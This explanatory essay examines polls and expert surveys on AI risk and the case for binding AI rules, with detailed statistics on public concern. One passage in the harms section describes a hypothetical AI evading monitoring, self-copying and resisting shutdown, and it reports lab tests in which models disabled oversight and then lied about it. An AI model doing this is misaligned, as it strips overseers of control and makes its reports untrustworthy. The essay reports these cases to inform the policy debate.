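# Public and Expert Views on AI Risk and the Case for Stronger Action on Generative AI

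## Generative AI, its harms and the argument for stronger action

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a user's instructions. Since late 2022, hundreds of millions of people have started using it, and governments have argued over whether to regulate it by law or leave its safety mostly to the companies that build it. Advocates of stricter rules often cite polls of the public, surveys of AI researchers and open letters signed by well-known people, while their opponents dispute what can be concluded from them.

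### What generative AI is and who has a view on it

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US government's standards agency, uses the definition in an executive order of President Biden, which describes generative AI as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content. Developers train such a model by running a very large body of examples through it and adjusting its internal numerical settings until its output follows the patterns in the examples. The language models behind chatbots produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word and adding it. NIST notes that this method also explains why chatbots present falsehoods so confidently, since a statistically likely sentence can be false.

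Discussions of generative AI often use two related terms, "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean systems that can do many kinds of task. Today's leading chatbots are both generative and general-purpose. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The distinction has some practical importance, because warnings about extinction concern frontier models, while a fairly modest image generator can fake a photograph.

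OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had no consumer product until it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reports that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in the late summer of 2024 to 900 million by February 2026. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's website, put the weekly users of all the company's products above one billion by September 2026. These are the company's own counts, and a weekly user may ask only one question a week. In an independent poll by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 49% of 5,119 American adults said they use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Bengio and colleagues give adoption rates above 50% in Singapore and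 the United Arab Emirates and below 10% in many poorer countries.

Most of the opinion in the debate comes from three groups: the general public, AI researchers and campaigners. Pollsters reach the public through national surveys. AI researchers are harder to identify because nobody keeps a register of them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from University College London, therefore used a list of people who had recently published papers, including social scientists who study AI as well as engineers who build it. Campaigners, who press for rules, range from established rights groups such as Privacy International, whose *Collateral Damage* deals with generative AI's harm to people, to the organisers of the 2023 open letters, which called for a pause in development and warned of extinction. The groups overlap, since a researcher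 who signs an open letter is also campaigning. That signature is a different sort of evidence from the same person's answer to a survey.

### Harm, risk and extinction risk

A harm is damage to people, rights or institutions that has already happened and can be traced at least partly to an AI system. A risk is a harm that may happen, considered together with its likelihood and severity. Both NIST and Bengio and colleagues define risk in nearly this way, as a combination of probability and magnitude. O'Donovan and colleagues use the word more loosely, for possible threats to things people value, including livelihoods and democracies. Their usage is probably closer to what survey respondents have in mind, and it allows a person to report worry about a risk without having any view of how probable it is.

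The chatbot Grok, made by xAI and built into the social network X, is a clear case of present harm. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026 users could have Grok alter photographs of real people by typing a few words, and that some used it to undress children in photographs. It cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that Grok generated and that spread on X. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, it reported that X said it had put measures in place to stop Grok from making intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026).

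The words "at least partly" are needed because several parties share the blame, even though the damage is plain. A user typed each request, Grok produced the picture, and X gave it an audience. NIST adds that any talk of harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse. People with editing skills could fake nude photographs long before 2022, but Grok reduced the skill and time required, so more people could do it. It is much harder to establish how common such abuse is than to show that it occurs. Bengio and colleagues consider its occurrence well documented, but most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and victims often stay silent.

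Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to human extinction or to a similarly permanent loss of human control. The definition includes loss of control because the surveys do. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which O'Donovan and colleagues quote and criticise, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines would therefore be counted with someone who expects everybody to die.

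In one example of how people might lose control of AI, a company puts a highly capable system in charge of a large computing network. Training has left the system with a goal its developers did not intend. It hides its actions from monitoring software, copies itself to other machines, and blocks attempts to shut it down, until nobody can regain control. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for such scenarios: the system must be capable of escaping control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must have deployed it with the access it needs to do so. Parts of this scenario have occurred in laboratory tests. When told to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

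Experts disagree about whether humans could ever lose control of AI. Some consider extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet bring about a loss of control, in part because they failed at long tasks. That judgement rested on research published before December 2025, so it may not hold for later systems. By August 2026, according to Friar's figures, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of effort by AI agents for every working day of human labour.

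AI risks range from faked photographs to the end of human control, with AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and large-scale job losses in between. Extinction risk differs from the rest mainly in the evidence available for it. Investigators can count abusive images, at least in principle, but there are no past extinctions by AI from which to work out a frequency, so estimates rest on laboratory studies, theory and judgement. Everyone agrees that the severity would be extreme, so the dispute is about probability. A chance of one in ten would justify very different policies from a chance of one in a million. NIST's guidance leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That is reasonable for a manual on managing today's products, but a government deciding what to prepare for cannot leave them out so easily.

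### The argument in five premises

Campaigners differ in what they emphasise, but the case for stronger action generally comes down to this:

1. Informed people judge the dangers of AI to be serious.
2. AI is already causing harm.
3. The public is worried and wants rules.
4. Companies' voluntary commitments do not suffice.
5. Binding rules would do better, at an acceptable cost.

*Conclusion:* governments should adopt binding rules.

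A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep, such as the pledges leading AI companies made at the White House in 2023. A binding rule is a legal duty enforced through a regulator, a court or a penalty.

Premises 1 and 2 are both reasons to think there is a problem, and either might be enough without the other. A government could act on abusive images while dismissing extinction, or the reverse. Premise 3 bears on whether a democratic government has a mandate to act, but it does not show how dangerous AI is, since a frightened public can be wrong. Premises 4 and 5 turn a problem into a case for one particular remedy, and premise 5 is the most complex. It compares rules that mostly do not exist yet with the current state of affairs, and what counts as "acceptable" is a value judgement that no survey of experts can settle. "Binding rules" is also a broad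 category that includes both a duty to label synthetic images and a halt to all frontier development, and good evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

Many people in the debate accept some of these premises and reject others. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on the dangers that already trouble the public and to stop speculating about distant ones. In effect, they firmly accept premise 2 but have considerable doubts about any version of premise 1 that relies on extinction. Vergnolle accepts the harm too, but asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce the rules it has. The question is pointed because, when Grok was digitally undressing children, the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect only in the first week of December 2026.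 One can read this sequence as showing that general duties need specific prohibitions to back them up, or that another law will achieve little if regulators enforce it no better.

Someone might also accept the first four premises but hesitate over the fifth because of timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma alone does not justify either acting early or waiting. How cautious legislators should be depends on whether a bad rule is easier to repeal than the harm is to undo, and the answer will differ between a rule that requires labelling and one meant to prevent a loss of control.

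### How to read a survey

Premises 1 and 3 rest largely on surveys, and a few technical terms decide how much those surveys can bear.

In a probability sample, researchers draw respondents at random from a known population, so that each person's chance of selection is known. Pew's poll of 22 to 28 June 2026 used this kind of sample. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) explains that recruiters post letters to a random sample of addresses from the US Postal Service's list, which covers an estimated 90 to 98% of the population, and invite the adult with the next birthday in each household. People who agree join a standing panel, from which Pew samples for each poll. A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who chose to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their own sample as a convenience sample. They chose whom to invite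 at random, but from a list of authors they had compiled themselves rather than a list of all AI researchers.

The response rate is the share of people invited who answered, and it depends heavily on who is counted. In June 2026 Pew invited 4,069 panel members and 3,488 completed the survey, a rate of 86%. But most people Pew first approached never became active panel members. About 12% responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active by June. Multiplying the rates at each stage gives an overall rate of about 3% (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86). O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran their survey in June and July 2024, report 7.6%. They invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The published rate matches the number who started, and counting only those who finished gives 5.3%.

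So the better sample has the lower response rate. The response rate matters less than whether the people who answered differ from those who did not, and whether the researchers can correct for it. Pew can correct for many of these differences by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, using official figures on age, education, race and other traits. No comparable figures exist for AI researchers. Even Pew's weighting cannot fix a difference that nobody has measured, such as a greater willingness among worried people to answer questions about AI.

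Surveys often ask researchers for a probability and then report the mean or median answer. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 20%, while the median, the middle answer, is 5%. Both are correct, and a headline could use either. A mean that far above the median shows that a few high answers are pulling it up, but readers can't tell from either figure alone how widely the five disagree.

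The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of respondents and p is the share giving a certain answer. The multiplier 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if pollsters repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true figure. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin. For Pew's 3,488 respondents:

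1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,488) ≈ 0.0166, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 points, which is wider than the sample size alone would give. Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others, so the result depends on fewer people, and the margin is what a simple random sample of roughly 3,000 would give. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and the margin puts that figure between about 50 and 54%. The margin for a difference between two polls of this size is larger, at about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2), so a two-point shift from one year to the next may be due to chance. Margins are also wider for subgroups, such as 2.8 points for the 1,513 Republicans and Republican-leaning respondents in the June sample.

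The margin of error doesn't cover errors caused by the wording of a question or by people who never answered. The formula also assumes a random sample of the population in question. Applied to the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, it would give a margin of 1.5 points, smaller than Pew's, but that figure has no strict meaning because theirs was a convenience sample.

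## What polls mean by public concern and how much of it they find

Pollsters count several different answers as "concern" about AI, and the share of Americans who are concerned ranges from about 30% to about 80% depending on the question. A person can dislike the spread of AI in daily life without fearing for humanity, or distrust AI companies but enjoy their products. Anyone who cites public concern as a reason for new rules therefore has to specify which concern they mean.

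### Five questions and their results

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI makes them more excited or more concerned. Most of the other recent figures come from two polls on AI that Quinnipiac University in Connecticut ran in 2026. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, was the longer of the two and covered people's own jobs. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September under almost the same title, added a question on human survival.

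The September poll surveyed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac draws probability samples by dialing random landline and mobile numbers, and live interviewers ask the questions. The poll's margin of error is 3.5 points, about twice that of Pew's June poll.

| Kind of concern | What the pollster asked | Latest result |
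|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center: how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes respondents feel | June 2026: 52% more concerned, 37% equally concerned and excited, 9% more excited |
| More harm than good | Quinnipiac University Poll: whether, in "your day-to-day life", AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" | September 2026: 53% more harm, 34% more good |
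| Fear for human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll: how concerned respondents are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | September 2026: 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Fear for one's own job | Quinnipiac University Poll, to employed people: "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete" | March 2026: 30% very or somewhat concerned |
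| Distrust of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll: how much trust respondents have in the leaders of AI companies | September 2026: 74% not so much or none |

### What the middle answer hides

Pew varies the order of the first two answers, so that neither gains from its position, and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. More than a third of respondents chose that last answer in June. Some of them presumably feel strongly both ways. Others may feel mildly both ways, or may be indifferent, since the question has no separate answer for indifference.

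In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people must have been both. Even if everyone in Pew's 52% and everyone in its 9% would have told Quinnipiac they were concerned, the remaining 19 points of the 80% would have to come from the 37% in Pew's middle group. This suggests that at least half of that group is worried to some degree, though the estimate is rough because the two polls used different methods in different months.

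Campaigners and industry lobbyists can each add the Americans who are equally concerned and excited to their own side's total. A campaigner can then truthfully say that 89% of Americans are at least as concerned as excited, and a lobbyist that 46% are at least as excited as concerned.

The same thing happens with questions about harm. Quinnipiac's interviewers offered only "more good" and "more harm", and a majority chose harm. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability survey of 1,320 adults from the University of Pennsylvania, let people say that AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years would be equally positive and negative. In June and July 35% did so, while 39% expected a negative effect and 18% a positive one. Pessimists outnumber optimists in both polls, but they are a majority only in the one without a middle answer. (The questions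 also differ in subject, since one is about the respondent's daily life and the other about the country.)

Opinion also varies a lot by area of life. In March Quinnipiac found that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, but people were split on health care, at 45% to 43%. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, while 69% expected a negative one on privacy and data security. An overall answer of "more harm than good" combines positive expectations in some areas with negative ones in others.

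### Survival, misuse and autonomous AI

Of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, about half (38% of all respondents) were "very" concerned. The phrase "could potentially" threaten survival covers even a tiny chance, and a person who puts it at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. So the 73% can't be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone, or who think it likely. Still, the result doesn't seem to be due only to the phrasing, because a poll with different wording found something similar. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk.

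The timing may have raised both figures. Claims Journal describes a run of security incidents before the Quinnipiac poll, including a July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier result for the survival question, so we can't tell how much of the 73% was a reaction to the news. Answers on everyday harm barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September, so even if the incidents frightened people, their views of AI in their own lives did not get worse.

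The survival question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten humanity. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Since 73% were concerned about survival and only 33% chose autonomous agents, at least 40% of respondents were concerned about survival without considering autonomous agents the greater danger. Many of them may have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot. The distinction matters for policy because rules against misuse would require different things of a company than rules against losing control of a system.

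The question made people choose between two dangers, so the one-third figure for AI acting by itself excludes people who feared both but chose the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

### Jobs and companies

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing their own. In March, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. The gap was widest among the youngest adults, those born from 1997 to 2008. Of these, 81% expected fewer opportunities, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to be concerned about their own jobs (32% against 22%), though the two groups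 were almost equally pessimistic about jobs in general.

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out. She may be right, but the answers need not involve self-deception. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while nine in ten workers correctly expected to keep theirs.

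Annenberg asked a similar question in February and March, and 29% of all adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Since 30% of the sample was not working, the figure among people with jobs is about 41% (29 ÷ 70). The mention of reduced hours probably explains some of the difference from Quinnipiac's 30%, because workers can fear lower pay without expecting to lose their jobs.

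Distrust of AI companies is an opinion about people more than about technology. In September 45% of respondents told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all in the companies' leaders, 29% had "not so much" and only 3% had a lot. It is harder to say how much of this is hostility and how much is unfamiliarity. In March the pollster had asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. 47% said they did not, 5% said they did, and 46% chose the option "don't know enough". I therefore doubt that everyone in the 74% with little or no trust has a settled view of the executives, but hardly anyone expresses strong confidence under either wording.

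### The worried enthusiast

A programmer might use AI every day, expect it to do her a great deal of good, and still fear that a later system could end humanity. She would be among both the 34% who expect more good than harm and the 73% who are concerned about survival. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so she might pick any of its three answers, depending on whether she thinks a question about the present should include a future catastrophe.

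The 73% and the 34% add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the people in Quinnipiac's September sample must have given the same two answers as she did. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share would be about 25% (0.73 × 0.34). The true figure is probably between 7% and 25%, since people who expect AI to do good are likely to be less afraid of it, though sampling error affects both numbers.

In the Annenberg survey, people who said they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month were as likely to expect it to have a positive effect on the country as a negative one (29% each). Non-users were far more pessimistic, with 9% expecting a positive effect and 54% a negative one. But the two groups barely differed on privacy, with 69% of frequent users and 68% of non-users expecting a negative effect. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people more favourable towards it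 or whether people who already favour it use it more.

People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI report both more concern and more excitement about it. Among those who told Quinnipiac in March that they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 44% were very or somewhat excited. Among those who knew hardly anything, the figures were 31% and 12%. Respondents rated their own knowledge and may have overstated it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a nonprobability sample of 5,154 adults, quotes the researcher Ognyanova as saying that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

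The programmer's views don't fit well on a single scale from hopeful to worried, but they are consistent. She has a reason to want strict rules for frontier AI but little reason to want restrictions on the chatbot she uses at work.

### How countries compare

By Pew's measure, most other populations are less worried about AI than Americans. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and of 5,023 Americans that June. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50% in both Italy and the United States, and almost as high in Australia, Brazil and Greece. The table shows a selection of the results, in percent.

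| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Turkey | 26 | 35 | 19 | 20 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

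South Korea looks like the least concerned country mostly because 61% of its people said they were equally concerned and excited. The share who are at least as concerned as excited is 77% in South Korea, fairly close to the 88% in the United States. Israel has the lowest share, at 55%.

India's figure is low partly because a quarter of respondents gave no answer. Among Indians who did answer, about 26% were mainly concerned, which is still only half the American share. Americans mostly answered online, while interviewers worked face to face in India, Turkey, Nigeria and Israel, and by telephone in Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. This difference in method can't be the main explanation for the gaps between countries, although people may be franker online than with an interviewer, since Italians interviewed by telephone and Brazilians interviewed in person were about as worried as Americans.

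In a survey of 32 countries published in June, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52% on average) and also the most likely to be excited (56%). Poushter and colleagues had earlier found older adults more likely to be mainly concerned in 18 of 25 countries. Both results can be true because Ipsos let people report both feelings. Young people can be more nervous than older adults but even more excited, and few of them would then call themselves mainly concerned. The surveys also covered different countries about a year apart.

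Neither survey measured salience, meaning how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Almost two-thirds did not name it, no doubt including many who would tell a pollster they were concerned about AI.

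### Why some populations worry less

Researchers have tested several explanations by comparing groups within countries. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, against 18% of those under 35. Greeks who were online almost constantly were less likely to be concerned than those online less often (20% against 52%), and British men were less likely to be concerned than British women (32% against 47%). Awareness also seems to matter, since 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Pew presents these comparisons one at a time, but young people also tend to be online more and to have heard more about AI, so some of the gaps may reflect the same underlying difference.

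The pattern within countries does not hold between them. The countries where the most people had heard a lot about AI were not the least worried, though they should be if hearing about AI calmed people. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between the share who had heard a lot about AI and the share mainly concerned is about +0.36 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), calculated from the percentages that Poushter and colleagues published. People in Japan and the United States had heard about AI to a similar extent, yet Americans were nearly twice as likely to be mainly concerned. Part of the weak positive relationship may come from countries such as India, where few people had heard much and many gave no answer.

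Trust in government is more closely related to concern. The same calculation gives a correlation of about −0.51 between concern and trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% had that trust and 19% were mainly concerned; in Greece the figures were 22% and 47%. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. There are exceptions, such as Australia, where 65% trusted their country to regulate AI but 49% were mainly concerned. The direction of cause is uncertain. Confidence in regulators might reassure people, but people who like AI might also see fewer ways for regulators to fail. Poushter and colleagues found that enthusiasm and trust generally go together in individuals too.

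Age can explain only some of the differences. India and Nigeria have young populations, but Japan and South Korea have two of the oldest in the world and are also less worried than the United States. Young Americans are also no longer less worried than Americans overall. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, slightly above the national figure.

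## How public concern has changed since 2021

American concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed at roughly the same level since. The clearest evidence is a question about AI in daily life that Pew Research Center has asked national samples six times. The results and dates below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Survey dates | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
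|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came in the seven and a half months between the second and third surveys. The second survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it is a fairly good measure of opinion before generative AI spread. Between those two surveys, the middle group shrank by ten points and the mainly excited group by five.

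Pew changed its method twice, but neither change coincides with the jump in concern. In 2021 the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. Pew had dropped that wording by December 2022, when the result was almost the same as before. Pew interviewed people only online until June 2024 and has since added some telephone interviews, but concern had levelled off before that change.

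### Testing the changes

Between 2025 and 2026 the share who were more concerned than excited went from 50% to 52%. Pew surveyed 5,023 people the first time and 3,488 the second. The margins of error were 1.6 points, according to the news site Mahoning Matters, and 1.8 points. The margin for the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins:

√(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points.

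The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. Since that range includes zero, the two-point difference may be due to chance. Rounding adds to the doubt, because Pew publishes whole percentages and the unrounded difference could be anywhere between one and three points. (Pew draws both samples from the same panel, so some people probably answered twice. That would make the comparison slightly more precise than the formula implies.)

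The 15-point rise since 2021 is far too large to be due to chance. Even if the 2021 survey had a margin of error of five points, which would be very large for Pew, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5.3 points.

Pew's steady figure doesn't prove that feelings have stopped changing, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The trend therefore depends on the starting year, with an eight-point rise since 2025 but almost no change since 2023. Pew's figure also dipped in 2025, to its lowest since the jump, but the dip was small enough to be chance.

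### Young adults became more worried as some older adults became less so

The overall share of people who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, partly because it rose in one age group and fell in another. This table gives the percentage for each group, using figures Pew published in August.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
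|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose in every age group in 2023. Since then it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The youngest group was the least concerned in 2023, and now the 50-to-64 group is. In its commentary, Pew focuses on the younger group and does not explain the fall among those aged 50 to 64, which is nearly as large as the rise among adults under 30.

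If the margin of error for each age group were as wide as six points, a change between two surveys would have to exceed about 8.5 points (6 × √2) to be statistically significant. Both shifts since 2023 are larger than that. The eight-point rise among young adults in the past year is slightly smaller, but Gallup, using a different question, found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

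Turnover in the under-30 group can't account for much of the rise in concern between 2021 and 2026. Roughly two in five of the under-30s in 2026 were still under 18 in November 2021, and some of the earlier group have since turned 30. If those who were in the group both times had stayed at 31% mainly concerned, about nine in ten of the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned to bring the average up to 55%. Many young adults must have changed their minds. Some of them had been more excited than concerned, since the share of under-30s with that view fell from 25% to 11%.

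### The gap between the parties closed

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then by another five points, while Republicans' concern fell by nine points after 2023.

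People may worry less about a technology when their own party oversees it. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country to do so. Party control can't be the whole explanation, though, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president.

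Democrats and Republicans are equally concerned about AI in daily life, but Democrats are more pessimistic about its effect on their work. The Washington Times (2026) cites an Axios-Harris poll in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

### More Americans expect AI to take jobs

Pew asked in 2024 and 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, well beyond sampling error. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs. The increase came mainly from people who had thought AI would make little difference, whose share fell from 14% to 10%, and from those who were unsure.

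The rise was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a faster rise in that age group, from 62% to 75% in one year. Among all adults, 79% told Gallup in 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025.

Workers' fears for their own jobs have grown too, from a much lower level. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The poll, which Gallup (2026) ran from 3 to 24 August, included only 507 workers and had a margin of error of up to six points. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change from 20% to 27% is also about seven points, so the one-year rise is of borderline statistical significance.

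Marketplace (2023) reported a longer-term increase in the figure, from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, after several years with little change. In a separate Gallup survey in February 2026, 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their jobs within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY.

### Britain had a similar rise

British surveys also record more worry after 2022, though each measures it differently. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the fourth round of a tracker survey by the UK's science and technology ministry, asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI. In summer 2022, 292 people answered "scary" and 171 "worried". Two years later, 444 answered "scary" and 289 "worried", increases of 52% and 69%, while the online sample had grown by only about 15%. DSIT adds that the words people chose had changed little since August 2023,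 so most of the change happened between July 2022 and August 2023. Pew's entire jump falls within that period.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, have surveyed people about specific uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) compares results from 2022/23 with a probability sample of 3,513 people in late 2024. According to the institute's press release, concern rose for all six uses that both surveys covered, while people thought the uses about as beneficial as before. Concern about software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%, the largest increase the press release highlights.

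Only 18% of people in the later survey had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, so the increase probably reflects a change in how people feel about AI in general rather than knowledge of this use. The institute warns that its comparisons are only indicative, because the first survey left out Northern Ireland and the second deliberately recruited more people from some groups.

After 2023, British opinion seems to have become somewhat more negative, while Pew's total stayed level. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) describes a poll of more than 2,000 adults that found more worry, anxiety and fear than a year earlier, although curiosity was still the most common emotion. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. If both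 figures came from random samples of about 2,000 people, the margin of error for the difference would be around three points, so the rise is probably real but small.

### Possible causes

Pew's figure jumped in the same months that ChatGPT spread, news coverage followed and the open letters of 2023 appeared, so timing can't show which of them contributed. The later plateau helps somewhat, because a cause that kept growing after 2023 should have kept raising the figure unless something else was lowering it.

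DSIT has some indirect evidence that news affects opinion. In 2023 more people in Northern Ireland remembered stories about a police data breach, and concern about data breaches also rose. DSIT concludes that the media "may be an important contextual factor". But those stories were about data rather than AI, and DSIT did not test whether the people who saw them became more worried than others. People who already worry about data may also be more likely to remember such stories.

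**Company leaders' warnings.** In an analysis of social media posts about AI, DSIT found that news outlets often sensationalised the risks, and that many drew on one well-known technology figure's warnings about a threat to humanity. Such warnings therefore circulate widely. A pollster could test whether they change opinions by showing a warning to a random half of respondents before asking about concern, but the trend surveys include no such experiment.

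OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after Pew had finished its survey, so the attack can't explain the rise in concern among young adults. Users abused Grok to undress people in photographs between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, but overall concern changed by no more than chance could explain. The incidents may also have raised fears about human survival, but Quinnipiac's September poll can't show whether they did.

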